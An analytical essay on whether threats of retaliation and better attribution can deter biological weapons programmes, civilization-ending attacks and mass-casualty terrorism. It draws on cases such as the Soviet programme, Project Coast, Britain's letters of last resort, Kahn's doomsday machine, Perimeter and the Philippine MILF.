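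In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the military had caused the outbreak. American and Russian researchers then worked out that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the site on the day of the leak.

A leak that killed dozens of people in a large city did not prove that the programme existed, so ordinary laboratory work was even less likely to. The best evidence came from Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes and defected to Britain in October 1989. Even then, the British and American governments complained to the Soviet government only in private, partly because they did not want to weaken Mikhail Gorbachev while the Cold War was ending.

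For most of the programme's life, a (here the chance that outsiders could prove it existed) was low. When a finally rose, r (the chance of punishment) stayed low because the West had more important business with Moscow. Nobody seems to have made a serious threat, so we cannot conclude from this case that one would have failed. But the ban had no inspections, which left Soviet leaders with little to fear from cheating and no good way to check that the Americans were complying.

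Deterrence may still have kept the Soviet Union from using its biological weapons. There is no good evidence that it ever attacked another country with them. American nuclear weapons could explain that, but so could the lack of a war in which Soviet leaders wanted to use biological weapons.

### A programme its own government barely controlled

South Africa had also joined the convention when its apartheid government started Project Coast, a secret chemical and biological programme, in the early 1980s. An army cardiologist, Wouter Basson, ran it through front companies. In another essay for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the biosecurity researcher Gregory Lewis writes that the programme fell far short of its goals. It made small amounts of poison for assassinations and pursued implausible ideas, such as agents that would kill people of only one race. Fraud was widespread. Basson later stood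 trial on charges including murder and fraud, and was acquitted in 2002.

Lewis suspects that a programme like this may carry on even when the government above it has good reason to stop, because the people running it weigh their own gains and losses. Suppose the state expects to gain 50 from a programme and lose 80 through sanctions, so it should close the programme. If a manager gains 20 in money and status and personally expects to lose only 5, the manager still has reason to continue and to tell the government as little as possible. Sanctions on the state would not change this, though a threat to prosecute the manager might.

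### Whom attribution can deter

Lewis's essay is mainly about what governments would gain if they could reliably trace biological attacks. He starts from the fact that identification threatens only an attacker who needs to stay hidden.

Some attackers need more secrecy than others. A state that wants to start a war between two rivals, by making its attack on one look like the work of the other, must conceal its role completely. A state that uses disease against its own citizens may need only a barely plausible denial to keep foreign governments from intervening. Tracing the attack would ruin the first plan, because the two rivals would have no reason to fight each other. It would make the second riskier by raising the chance of foreign intervention. If states expect investigators to succeed, secret attacks become less attractive, and so does developing the weapons for them.

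Some attackers don't mind being identified. A state might want biological weapons as a "poor man's atomic bomb", to frighten off stronger enemies, and that works only if the enemies know about them. Others may want their victims to know who was responsible. Lewis suggests that Russia's use of Novichok, which clearly implicates Moscow, may have been a way of intimidating defectors while officially denying involvement. But biological weapons are illegal and widely abhorred, so even a state that openly goes to war may want to conceal that it has used them. If most states want to hide their use of biological weapons, attribution could deter a wide range of attacks.

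Lewis also doubts that the states most likely to want these weapons will weigh the risks sensibly. Personal dictatorships may be more willing to defy international law, and they are prone to misjudgement and infighting. Secrecy makes this worse because fewer people can question the plan. He concludes only that attribution is an unreliable way to deter such states, not that deterring them is impossible.

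### Deterrence by difficulty

A state that learns of better forensic methods may try to defeat them instead of abandoning its weapons programme. Lewis argues that attribution can still deter it, for three reasons. Technology may permanently favour investigators, although he thinks nobody yet knows whether it does. Evading attribution also costs money and may force the state to accept a less destructive weapon. And the state can't be sure which methods it has to defeat, since some may be secret and others may not be developed until years after the attack. He calls the overall effect "deterrence by difficulty".

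Even a small evasion cost can be enough to deter an attack. In the earlier example, an attack with an expected gain of 50, an expected punishment of 32 and a preparation cost of 10 left the attacker with a net gain of 8. Suppose better forensics raises a from 0.2 to 0.4, which doubles the expected punishment to 64, but the attacker finds a way to bring a back down to 0.2. If that costs less than 8, the attack still goes ahead and the new forensics has only made it more expensive. If it costs more than 8, the attacker gives up, even though the evasion would have worked.

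### Would attribution cut biological weapons activity by a quarter?

Lewis estimates that effective attribution would reduce future biological weapons activity worldwide by 10% to 25%. The upper figure comes from his speculation that the prospect of a secret attack accounts for about half of the reason states pursue these weapons, and that attribution could remove at most half of that. He doesn't explain the lower figure, but it would follow if attribution removed only a fifth of the appeal of secret attacks.

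The result depends heavily on the first guess. The same reasoning gives a reduction of 6% to 15% if secret attacks account for 30% of states' motives, and 16% to 40% if they account for 80%. Lewis notes that there is little evidence, since states hide their current programmes and the people behind past ones have good reason not to keep records.

According to Alibek, Soviet planners meant their main biological weapons for a total war with the West, in which the source of an attack would have been obvious, so better forensics would have done little to discourage them. South Africa's Project Coast, by contrast, made poisons for secret killings, which depend on avoiding attribution, but the government had weak control over the programme.

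Reducing states' motives may also not reduce their activity by the same proportion. Suppose a programme is worth 100 to a state and attribution cuts this to 75. The state will continue unchanged if the programme's drawbacks, including any expected punishment, amount to 60, but will abandon it if they amount to 80. A 25% fall in motive therefore produces a 25% fall in activity only if the right number of states are close to giving up.

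Even if the estimate is right, the risk of a global catastrophe could fall by less. Attribution might discourage small programmes aimed at assassination but not large military ones. Some states would also switch to chemical poisons or sabotage. The estimate seems most useful as a rough upper limit on what attribution can do alone, and Lewis claims little more for it. He expects better intelligence about hidden programmes to achieve more, because it can also deter states that want to build a weapon in secret and reveal it later.

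### Which states does the United States accuse?

In its report on other countries' compliance with the convention in 2024, the U.S. State Department (2025) accused two countries of having offensive programmes and was more cautious about another two. All four governments deny having biological weapons.

| State | American assessment | What the state has declared |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | Has an offensive programme and is violating the convention | "Nothing new" in its biodefence research; no mention of its military sites |
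| North Korea | Has a dedicated national offensive programme and is violating the convention | In 1990, that it had nothing to report; no declarations since |
| Iran | Has not abandoned its intention to research agents for offensive purposes | Some defensive studies but no biodefence programme; only two declarations since 2011, both incomplete |
| China | Has done research with possible weapons uses, and may not have eliminated its old programme | Annual declarations since 1989, none of which mentions an offensive programme |

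The report says that Russia absorbed the Soviet programme instead of dismantling it. Its evidence includes expensive renovations in 2024 at a military institute in Sergiyev Posad that once turned viruses into weapons. Russia has also made it a crime to disclose information about the Soviet programme. American officials admit that they find it hard to tell Iran's permitted medical and defensive research from the forbidden kind, and that they don't know whether Iran's leaders have ordered anyone to keep a weapons option open.

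The published evidence is thin, because much of what the American government knows is secret. A new laboratory could be part of a weapons programme or of ordinary research into disease. The political scientist Tristan Volpe, another contributor to the Nuclear Threat Initiative collection, places biotechnology in a "dead zone" for arms control because military and civilian work look alike, and the technology is so widespread in the civilian economy that inspections would be very intrusive.

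A missing declaration is even weaker evidence. Just over 110 of the convention's 186 members submitted one in 2024, and hardly any of the roughly 75 that did not can be making weapons. Russia makes the same weak inference about its opponents. The Russian International Affairs Council's *Biology is Changing, and the BWC is Falling Behind* reports that a Russian ambassador accused Germany in May 2026 of running a military biological programme in Ukraine, and it treats Germany's failure to submit a declaration that year as support for the charge. Siegmann notes that independent investigators have debunked Russia's similar claims about the United States and Ukraine.

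Suspicions that a country had a biological weapons programme have been right about half the time. The Nuclear Threat Initiative cites a study by the historian W. Seth Carus, who found that 44 countries had come under suspicion since 1915. He judged that 23 had or probably had a programme, three only considered one, and 18 probably never had one. American accusations also have a mixed record. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US government claimed that the country had mobile biological weapons laboratories, which did not exist.

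The American judgement of Russia has also varied. Arms Control Today reported in 2005 that the State Department had listed Russia, along with Cuba, Syria and others, as breaking the convention. By 2019 the United States said only that it could not conclude that Russia had met its duty to disarm, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The 2021 finding was firmer, stating that Russia "maintains an offensive BW program", as quoted in a text from the U.S. Congress. Outsiders cannot tell whether new evidence or a new approach to the old evidence explains the change. The accusation against Russia is still better supported than most, because it starts from a programme that undoubtedly existed and that Russia has never fully opened to inspection.

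China's experience with chemical weapons suggests that inspections can ease suspicion. China declared a small former chemical programme in 1997, and international inspectors had carried out more than 500 inspections by 2024, according to the Arms Control Association's *Chemical and Biological Weapons Status at a Glance*. American allegations about Chinese chemical weapons have since become milder. There are no equivalent inspections to address the biological weapons that the United States believes China once made in Beijing and Lingbao.

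### What happens after a programme comes to light

In 1961 the strategist Fred Iklé complained that governments thought a lot about how to detect breaches of arms control agreements but very little about how to respond to them. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative collection, Amanda Moodie Muldowney of the National Defense University applies his argument to biological weapons. An accused state can obstruct inspectors, blame the other side, call the evidence fake or declare the agreement obsolete, and she says Russia has done all of these. Few governments have announced how they would respond to a violation, so a state considering a programme has to guess both r and C, and may underestimate them.

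The usual punishment is sanctions. In May 2024 the United States imposed them on three Russian government bodies that it linked to chemical and biological weapons, and on four companies that supported those bodies. Muldowney reports that sanctions tend to work better when many countries take part and the target knows exactly what it must do to have them lifted. But according to the U.S. State Department report, the United States held no talks with Russia about the Russian biological programme that year. Without such talks, Russian officials may reasonably assume that the sanctions would stay in place whatever they did, which makes q high.

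American law is supposed to make punishment for *using* these weapons more automatic. Stricker (2026) argues that the European finding on Alexei Navalny's death may oblige the US government, under a 1991 act, to make its own determination within 60 days and impose new sanctions on Russia. A fixed deadline should raise r unless governments can ignore it. Stricker wants Congress to press the administration to comply.

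### Nuclear threats against biological attack

Nuclear retaliation is the heaviest punishment a state can threaten. The American nuclear policy reviews of 2018 and 2022 both said that the United States might use nuclear weapons first, in extreme circumstances, after a non-nuclear strategic attack. A deadly enough biological attack could count as one. *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (Liang, 2026) reports that senior Pentagon officials confirmed in August 2026 that this declared policy would not change. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, had already praised the version from President Trump's first term, according to Arms Control Today's *Pentagon Review to Assess Strategic Numbers*.

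Other American officials are less specific. The Pentagon's Robert Kadlec warned that the United States could respond to a biological attack in a wide range of ways, according to Tune (2026), *Dr. Robert Kadlec Unveils National Biodeterrence Efforts at DTRA-NDU Report Rollout*. Vagueness avoids committing the government to a nuclear strike it might not want to carry out, but it also lets an attacker assume that the response would be mild.

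The threat to Iraq in 1991 is the best argument for threatening nuclear retaliation. But it was made during a war, when it would have been obvious who had fired any missiles. If an attacker releases a disease in secret and the probability of attribution, a, falls from 1 to 0.2, the expected punishment in the earlier Iraq example falls from 80 to 16.

Siegmann opposes threatening nuclear retaliation for biological attacks, partly because she thinks such threats could weaken the taboo against using nuclear weapons at all. She also doubts that the threats have worked, because accusations of biological weapons programmes have continued despite them. This second argument is weaker, because the threats are aimed at states that use biological weapons, and hardly anyone would believe a threat to launch a nuclear strike in response to a hidden laboratory.

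A more serious difficulty is that Russia, China and North Korea have nuclear weapons. A government that answered a Russian biological attack with a nuclear strike would risk losing its own cities, so even certain proof of Russia's guilt might not make the strike worthwhile. Iran is the only one of the four states in the American report that could not reply with a nuclear strike. The threat of nuclear retaliation is therefore more credible against Iran, where the case is weaker, than against Russia and North Korea, which Washington says have offensive programmes.

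Colby recommends acquiring more limited nuclear options for use against nuclear-armed opponents in general. He argues that a president might refuse to order a strike out of all proportion to the dispute. Neither he nor the commander who spoke alongside him presented these weapons as a reply to biological attack, but the same reasoning applies. Suppose a is 0.5. A threat of massive retaliation, with C at 4,000 and r at 2%, imposes an expected cost of 40 on the attacker, which is too little to deter an attack with an expected gain of 50. Threatening a limited strike, with C at 1,000 and r at 12%, would raise the expected cost to 60 and deter the attack.

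That works only if the attacker believes the defender would risk a nuclear reply. If the attacker's own arsenal lowers r to 5%, the expected loss from the limited strike falls to 25, and the attack goes ahead.

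## Can retaliation deter an attack that ends or cripples civilization?

Retaliation may be too dangerous for the victim if the attacker has nuclear weapons, and it may be impossible if the attack destroys the victim's whole society. If a disease killed most of the world's people, the laboratories and police forces that might have traced it would stop working, and so would the governments that might have ordered retaliation. The chance of identifying the attacker (a) and the chance that punishment follows (r) would both drop towards zero.

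Even if some officials survived and knew who was responsible, retaliating would not save anyone. It would not build a useful reputation either, since after a collapse there might be no future attackers to discourage. Anyone planning such an attack can work this out, so a threat to retaliate is hard to believe even if the victim means it.

The attack may also harm the attacker, who lives on the same planet. Let V be everything the attacker has to lose, and d the share of it that a successful attack would destroy anyway. Retaliation can take away only what is left. If success is certain, attacking pays when

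B > d × V + a × r × (1 − d) × V

Suppose V is 100 and retaliation is also certain. If the attack would destroy 90% of what the attacker values, anyone with a B below 90 holds back without a threat, so the threat matters only to attackers with a B between 90 and 100. If the attack would destroy just 10%, the threat stops everyone with a B between 10 and 100. For someone who values nothing that the attack or retaliation could destroy, V is zero and no threat makes any difference. Retaliation therefore seems to add almost no deterrence against the very worst attacks, because anyone who wants to live would hold back anyway, and the threat gives the remaining attackers nothing to fear.

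Torres (2016), in *Who would destroy the world?*, argues that most terrorists and states need humanity to survive. The Irish Republican Army could not have won Northern Ireland by destroying global society. A North Korean government that wanted more territory would struggle to control that territory if its attack caused a nuclear winter and harvests failed worldwide.

In the early 1980s, Fidel Castro urged Moscow to take a harder line against the United States and even suggested nuclear strikes, according to interviews with former Soviet officials described in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009). He stopped after Soviet officials told him what the strikes would do to Cuba's environment.

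But this argument applies only to attacks that succeed. A failed attempt leaves police, courts and armies intact, and most attempts at something this difficult would probably fail. An attacker with a 10% chance of success runs a 90% risk of facing people who can still investigate and punish.

### Submarines and letters

The Cold War suggests that retaliation can deter such an attack. An all-out nuclear strike could have destroyed either the United States or the Soviet Union as a functioning society, yet each relied for decades on the threat of retaliation, and neither launched one.

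Soviet leaders seem to have taken the threat seriously. In a 1972 exercise, they heard that an American attack would kill 80 million Soviet citizens and destroy 85% of the country's industrial capacity. A general who was there recalled that Leonid Brezhnev trembled when asked to push a button, and wanted to know whether this was "definitely an exercise". A Soviet defence ministry study had concluded in 1968 that Moscow could not win a nuclear war even by striking first.

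According to Burr and Savranskaya, Soviet military officials paid no attention to the environmental effects of nuclear war before the 1970s, so fear of those effects cannot explain their caution in 1968. The main danger they saw then must have been American retaliation. But in the same interviews, officials maintained that the Soviet Union never intended to use nuclear weapons first. If that is true, there was less to deter. Officials recalling their own motives years later are also not the most reliable witnesses.

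Part of the argument does not apply to nuclear deterrence, because missiles usually reveal where they came from and some of the victim's forces can survive to retaliate. Strategists call this retaliation a second strike. Submarines are the best-known way to make a second strike possible, since they are hard to find in the deep ocean. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Nuclear Modernization Programs* reports that the United States has 14 missile submarines, with eight to ten on patrol at any time. Britain has four and has kept one on patrol continuously since 1969.

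If an attacker had a 90% chance of finding and sinking each submarine, it would have a 90% chance of eliminating a force with one submarine at sea, but only a 43% chance of eliminating a force with eight. This assumes that the chances are independent, but a breakthrough in detection would threaten every submarine at once.

The submarines are also easier to reach near land. Peck (2026), in *US Navy fears ballistic missile subs can be hit by drones*, reports that the navy is looking for better ways to protect them and their shore bases. Missiles that survive an attack must then get through the enemy's defences. Russian leaders have long believed that American missile defence could one day undermine the credibility of their retaliation, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026).

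A surviving submarine makes retaliation possible, but someone must still be willing to retaliate. Britain addresses this with "letters of last resort". Gower, a former submarine commander and senior nuclear official, explains in *United Kingdom* (2019) that each new prime minister writes to tell the submarine captains what to do if an attack has destroyed the government and its communications. A captain may open the letter only after a long series of checks. Because the crew might have nobody left to ask, the submarine carries everything it needs to launch and needs no code from outside.

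Only the prime minister knows what the letters to Britain's nuclear submarine captains say. Forces News lists four likely instructions: retaliate, don't retaliate, use your own judgement, or join the American or Australian forces if possible. Pashby reports in *Command options for PMs' apocalypse letters to nuke sub captains* that the Ministry of Defence says it has no information on the options.

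The writer Ron Rosenbaum thinks this arrangement is "insane" because telling the world that Britain only *might* retaliate undercuts mutual assured destruction, according to the Prindle Institute's *The Letters of Last Resort and MAD Ethics*. Gower disagrees because an enemy can't rule out that the letter orders a strike, whatever the prime minister has written. Iraq's restraint in 1991 supports Gower's view, since even a small chance of nuclear retaliation may have been enough to deter it. Certain retaliation would deter a few more attackers, but a prime minister who thinks revenge is pointless can still benefit from the enemy's doubt.

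### Kahn's doomsday machine

In his 1960 book *On Thermonuclear War*, Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at RAND, imagined a device that would remove this doubt. The United States would spend perhaps $10 billion to build a machine able to destroy all human life, bury it thousands of feet underground and connect it through a computer to hundreds of sensors around the country. If, say, five nuclear bombs exploded on American territory, the computer would set off the machine. *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014) reprints the passage.

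The machine would kill everyone, including the attacker, so nobody would need to survive the attack, identify who launched it or find the resolve to retaliate. As long as the machine worked, a × r would be 1.

Kahn said the doomsday machine seemed to be the "ideal" deterrent against a direct attack, but he thought nobody should build it. The Hudson Institute lists the six qualities he wanted in a deterrent: frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, not prone to accidents, and controllable. The machine does well on the first four. But a coding error could set it off, and nobody could intervene once it started. Kahn objected that a failure would kill too many people and kill them too automatically.

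The machine could deter most attacks and still raise the risk of extinction. Suppose, for illustration, that without the machine there is a 1% chance each year of a nuclear attack that kills a tenth of humanity. The machine cuts the chance of an attack to 0.1%, but any attack now kills everyone. The expected number of deaths is the same as before, but humanity now faces a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, plus any risk from accidents.

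Kahn also considered extending the threat to lesser offences. The United States would publish a criminal code for the Soviet Union, and the computer would blow up the world if it detected a violation. He expected the Soviets to hurry to build their own machine and publish their own code. The first paragraph of each code would probably forbid the other side from having such a machine.

Kahn's machine would make it much easier for someone who wanted to kill everyone to do so, because they would only have to explode five bombs in the country it was meant to protect.

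Kahn's less extreme "Homicide Pact Machine" would guarantee only that each side destroyed the other. It has many of the same drawbacks, though he noted that practical people would rather be killed by the enemy than by their own equipment.

### Perimeter

The Soviet Union built something between a submarine force and Kahn's machine to make retaliation possible even if an attack killed the leadership in Moscow. Podvig (2026), in *Is the Dead Hand back?*, explains how it works.

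From the early 1970s, Soviet forces planned mainly to retaliate after absorbing an attack. When the early-warning system detected an attack, the leadership could issue a "preliminary command", which allowed command posts to transmit a launch order if they received one. If a post then lost contact with the leadership and had confirmation of an attack, such as nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, it could issue the order itself. Perimeter is one of several systems for delivering that order. Its command missiles fly over the country and transmit the order by radio, and missiles that have survived in their silos launch without any action by their crews.

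People often call the whole arrangement the Dead Hand, but it's unclear whether the system ever worked without a human decision. In the interviews that Burr and Savranskaya describe, one Soviet general recalled that the military had explored automatic triggers and dropped them as too dangerous and unreliable. Several other officials remembered an automatic system that the military had installed for use only in a crisis. Podvig cites a Soviet document showing that the system did not run automatically at the time, and a retired Russian general who says it can now run with or without automatic operation.

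Podvig thinks that if the rule is to launch once certain conditions are met, it hardly matters whether an officer turns a key when a red light comes on or a circuit launches the missiles automatically. He worries more about the earlier step, when people or computers interpret the warning data. A Soviet command centre once issued a preliminary command by mistake. Only one missile division raised its readiness, because the others recognised the error.

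Russia still maintains the system. Danwatch's *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (2026) uses procurement records to describe an upgrade of a command bunker in the Urals between 2018 and 2024, with enough steel for three Eiffel Towers. Podvig accepts the upgrade but says the system could not have been reactivated because it was never switched off.

Perimeter was secret, so it could not have added much to American fear of Soviet missiles. The Dish's *The Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009) quotes the journalist Nicholas Thompson, who found that the Soviets had built it partly to deter themselves. A leader who believes that the first enemy missile will destroy any chance of a reply has a strong reason to launch as soon as a warning appears, even if it may be false. With Perimeter, the leader could wait. WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* quotes an article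 in which a man familiar with the system said the aim was to "cool down all these hotheads".

| System | Problem it addresses | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Submarines at sea | The attack might destroy every weapon | Somebody must still order a strike |
| Letters of last resort | The attack might kill everyone able to give the order | The order may be not to retaliate |
| Kahn's doomsday machine | Survivors might see no point in retaliating | An accident kills everyone |
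| Perimeter | The attack might cut the leaders off from their forces | The warning may be false |

These systems raise the attacker's estimate of r, but the inequality multiplies r by what the attacker has left to lose, so they do little to deter one who has little. They also depend on the attack being easy to recognise. Sensors can register a nuclear explosion at once, but an engineered virus may look like an ordinary outbreak for weeks, and no sensor can identify the laboratory it came from. A submarine captain who opened the letter after a pandemic might not know where to aim the warheads.

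### Attacks that leave survivors and time

An attack could cripple a society without destroying its armed forces. A long national blackout would do little to a submarine already on patrol, and the crew would at first be safe from an epidemic on land. Retaliation would remain possible, but attribution would be harder because it needs working laboratories and police. A government that wants its threat of retaliation to remain credible therefore has to protect its investigators and their samples as well as its missiles, or have allies who could take over the investigation.

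A slow pandemic would leave more time to find its source. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues class an engineered virus as a "cascading risk", one that reaches global scale through many moderate steps. Each step gives people another opportunity to contain it, and investigators can work while it spreads. If they have a 10% chance of finding the source each month, their chance of finding it is 27% if the government keeps functioning for three months and 72% if it lasts a year. The 10% figure may be optimistic, since the anthrax investigation took seven years.

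Even then, the victim might not want to retaliate straight away. The attacker's laboratory could hold information about the virus, or even a vaccine, and bombing it would destroy both. The victim would probably do better to demand the information and promise restraint in return. This is compellence, and the usual difficulty is making such a promise believable. An attacker who foresaw this might count on the victim delaying retaliation.

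Retaliation is most useful against attackers who expect to escape their own attack. They might have a vaccine or a remote shelter, or believe that the disease won't reach them. Suppose V is 100, B is 50, and the attacker thinks d is only 0.1. The attack looks worth 50 − 10 = 40. A threat with a × r at 0.5 adds an expected loss of 0.5 × 0.9 × 100 = 45, which is more than 40, so the attacker holds back.

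Attackers' efforts to protect themselves can also help investigators. A state would find it hard to hide a mass vaccination campaign against a disease that nobody had caught, and a country that stayed healthy while its neighbours fell ill would attract suspicion. A small group that vaccinated only its own members would be much harder to spot.

If the attacker has misjudged the spread and d is really 0.9, correcting the mistake can also stop the attack. The attacker would lose 90 to gain 50, so no threat is needed. The briefing for Castro apparently worked like this. Convincing evidence that a pathogen would spread back to the country that released it may therefore prevent some attacks that investigators could never trace. The same evidence might attract someone who wanted the disease to reach everybody.

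### Why partial success is not enough

Nuclear deterrence has had to work on the leaders of a handful of states. If technology gave many more people the means to end civilization, deterrence could succeed with nearly all of them and still fail overall. If n actors each have a chance p of attacking in a given year, independently of one another, the chance of at least one attack over t years is

1 − (1 − p)^(n × t)

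Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 actors could carry out such an attack, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of attacking in any year. Suppose also that deterrence stops some of them completely and has no effect on the rest.

| Share deterred | Actors not deterred | Risk per year | Risk over 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 9.5% | 99.3% |
| 9 in 10 | 100 | 1.0% | 39% |
| 99 in 100 | 10 | 0.1% | 4.9% |
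| 999 in 1,000 | 1 | 0.01% | 0.5% |

Deterring nine in ten attacks would be an extraordinary achievement for any police force, but it would still leave a 39% chance of an attack within 50 years. Police can also learn from the crimes they fail to prevent, but if the first successful attack ended civilization, nobody could improve the policy afterwards.

If the nine states that have nuclear weapons today each had the same 1 in 10,000 yearly chance, the total risk over 50 years would be only about 4%. We can therefore infer little from several decades without a nuclear war about how well deterrence would work against 1,000 actors. An increase in the number of actors can also cancel out the benefit of deterrence. If 10,000 actors had the means and deterrence still stopped nine in ten, the yearly risk would be back at 9.5%.

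The table probably overstates the benefit of deterrence, because it treats all the actors as equally dangerous. The actors who are easiest to deter may also be the least likely to attack. Suppose that ten of the 1,000 actors don't value survival and each have a 0.5% chance of attacking per year, while the other 990 together pose as much risk as those ten. The chance of at least one attack is still about 9.5% a year. Deterring all 990, or 99% of the actors, would reduce it only to 4.9%.

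Threats of retaliation also do little to prevent accidents. Torres imagines 500 people who each have a doomsday button and a 1% chance of pressing it by mistake in any decade. The chance that at least one of them does so within a decade is over 99%.

A tenfold cut would still help a great deal. In the first example, it raises the chance of avoiding an attack for 50 years from less than 1% to about 61%, and lengthens the average wait for the first attack from about ten years to about 100. People could use that time to develop better vaccines and disease surveillance, or to limit how many people have access to the most dangerous tools.

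The cut also multiplies the effect of the other defence layers. If those layers stop nine in ten of the attacks that deterrence fails to prevent, they lower the chance of a catastrophe within 50 years from 39% to about 5%. Without deterrence, the chance would be 39% even with those layers in place.

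## Can terrorists who want mass death be deterred?

After 11 September 2001, many American officials and scholars concluded that threats were useless against terrorists. President George W. Bush's administration wrote in its 2002 National Security Strategy that traditional deterrence "will not work against a terrorist enemy". In *Deterring Terrorism*, Trager and Zagorcheva (2006) identified three claims behind this view: terrorists are irrational, they value their goals above anything a government could threaten, and governments cannot find them. Trager and Zagorcheva argued that none of these claims rules out deterrence.

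### Irrational, fanatical and hard to find

An individual bomber may be delusional, but a group has to raise money, find recruits and plan for months or years. Trager and Zagorcheva point out that groups took up suicide bombing because it had won concessions from democracies, and that they often work with partners whose beliefs they reject. Deterrence requires only that opponents' decisions depend to some extent on what they expect to gain or lose.

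Governments can often find terrorists when they make it a priority. Abu Sayyaf, a Philippine kidnapping gang with links to al-Qaeda, had known bases on two islands. A government can also set back a group's cause without finding any of its members, for example by blocking its fund-raising or sending aid to its enemies.

Trager and Zagorcheva consider motivation the most serious difficulty in deterring terrorists. They sort groups by how much each values its political goals compared with life, liberty and property, and by whether the state making the threat could accept any of those goals.

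| | The state could accept some of the group's goals | The state could accept none of them |
|---|---|---|
| Less motivated group | Threaten life, liberty or property | Threaten life, liberty or property |
| Highly motivated group | Threaten the political goals | Deterrence is temporary at best |

Suppose a group values its local cause at 200, and helping al-Qaeda would bring it money and training worth 20. The group thinks there is a 50% chance that the United States would find out, and that it would then reduce the group's chance of winning locally by 30 percentage points. The expected loss from helping is 0.5 × 0.3 × 200 = 30, which is more than the gain of 20, so the group refuses. If it valued its cause at 400, the expected loss would be 60. Devotion to a cause can make people indifferent to death, but it also gives them more to lose if the cause is harmed. The threat works only if the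 United States would otherwise stay out of the local conflict.

Trager and Zagorcheva thought that only parts of the al-Qaeda network were both highly motivated and completely opposed to the United States. Such a group may hold back to prepare a bigger attack, so a year without attacks does not necessarily mean the threat has fallen. Stronger defences can still reduce what any of these groups expects to gain.

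### The Philippine case

The Moro Islamic Liberation Front (MILF) was fighting for Muslim self-rule in the southern Philippines. It had opened its main camp to foreign fighters at Osama bin Laden's request and had ties to Jemaah Islamiah, the network behind the 2002 Bali bombing. After September 2001 the United States threatened to put the MILF on its list of terrorist organisations, which would have restricted its fund-raising abroad. The American ambassador also warned that the MILF's region could lose $30 million in aid.

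In November 2002 the Moro Islamic Liberation Front (MILF) promised to help arrest about 100 suspected al-Qaeda and Jemaah Islamiah operatives. It later gave the Philippine army intelligence for operations against Abu Sayyaf and another gang. American officials had raised the possibility of listing the MILF as a terrorist organisation before it made the promise, but the most explicit public warnings came in 2003, so those warnings can't have caused it.

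Trager and Zagorcheva compare this with the use of force against Abu Sayyaf. In the first half of 2002, about 1,300 American troops and more than 3,000 Philippine soldiers took part in an operation that killed several hundred of the group's members. Most of its leaders survived, and the group moved from one island to another.

Later events partly support the argument. The MILF signed a peace agreement in 2014, and its leaders took charge of a new autonomous region in 2019. But a deal with a group's leaders does not guarantee that every local commander will comply. In January 2015, Philippine police found and killed a Jemaah Islamiah bomb-maker living close to MILF territory, and 44 officers died in fighting with the MILF and other armed groups.

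Later events weakened another of Trager and Zagorcheva's examples, a 1996 agreement in which Hezbollah agreed not to attack targets inside Israel and Israel agreed not to attack Lebanese civilians. They judged that it had generally kept the conflict within limits. In July 2006, months after their article appeared, a Hezbollah raid across the border started a war in which the group fired thousands of rockets at Israel.

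Neither group was trying to kill as many people as possible. The Philippine case matters for mass-casualty terrorism mainly because it suggests that governments can deprive the most dangerous groups of camps and partners.

### Financiers, suppliers and hosts

A large attack usually needs people who provide money, equipment and shelter. Many of them are less committed than the attackers and have more to lose. A financier, for example, may own a business and have bank accounts that a government can freeze.

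Trager and Zagorcheva recommend threatening supporters early in the preparations for an attack, when success is still uncertain. Suppose a supporter values a successful attack at 100. While the plan has a 10% chance of success, it is worth 10 to them. If they have a 20% chance of being caught and punished, any penalty above 50 will deter them. Once the chance of success rises to 80%, the penalty must exceed 400.

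The certainty of punishment may matter more than its severity in deterring terrorists, as it seems to in ordinary crime. Sin (2024), in *Conceptualizing Deterrence of Terrorism in the Era of Strategic Competition*, cites a 2023 study by Wolfowicz and colleagues, who found that more arrests and convictions deter terrorism but longer sentences do not.

Governments can also pressure a group through its host or sponsor. In Sin's example, the United States tells Iran that it will hold Iran responsible for any Hezbollah attack on American interests, in the hope that Iran will restrain Hezbollah. This works only if Iran has enough influence to restrain Hezbollah and believes that doing so would spare Iran from punishment.

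In *Deterring Nuclear Terrorism*, Litwak (2016) thinks nobody can deter al-Qaeda or Islamic State from pursuing their apocalyptic goals. But he argues that a nuclear bomb or its ingredients would have to come from a state, and that threats can deter states.

### Could a state pass on a nuclear weapon unnoticed?

A government that fears retaliation might still attack if it could give a bomb to terrorists and stay anonymous. Lieber and Press (2013), in *The Sham of All Fears*, argue that it could not stay anonymous. They looked at how often investigators had traced conventional terrorist attacks, using data on more than 18,000 attacks from 1998 to 2008, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Who's Afraid of Nuclear Terrorism*.

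| Attacks | Share traced to a group |
|---|---|
| Up to 4 deaths | 40% |
| More than 100 deaths | 73% |
| 10 or more deaths, in the United States or a major ally | 97% (36 of 37) |

Once investigators have identified the group, finding its sponsor should be fairly easy. Most terrorist groups have only one or two state sponsors, and Lieber and Press counted Pakistan as the only sponsor of terrorism with nuclear weapons or enough material to make one. A government would also want to give its bomb to a group it had trusted for years, and investigators would look first at governments with long ties to the group. If they have a 97% chance of identifying the group and a 90% chance of then identifying its sponsor, the sponsor has only a 13% chance of escaping detection.

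American officials often worry that they could not match the debris from a nuclear explosion to its source. Lieber and Press reply in *States Will Not Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, a Belfer Center policy brief, that investigators usually solve terrorist attacks through intercepted calls, informants, routine detective work and tips from allies. They think officials who downplay these abilities weaken deterrence.

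The figures probably overstate how often investigators would identify a group that wanted to stay hidden, because many terrorists claim their attacks. Suppose investigators trace 73 of 100 attacks, including 50 that the attackers had claimed. They have then traced only 23 of the other 50, or 46%. The 97% figure is also uncertain because it rests on 37 attacks, which gives a 95% confidence interval from about 86% to nearly 100%. Early accusations can be wrong, too. The Spanish government first blamed the Basque group ETA for the Madrid train bombings of March 2004, but the bombers were Islamists.

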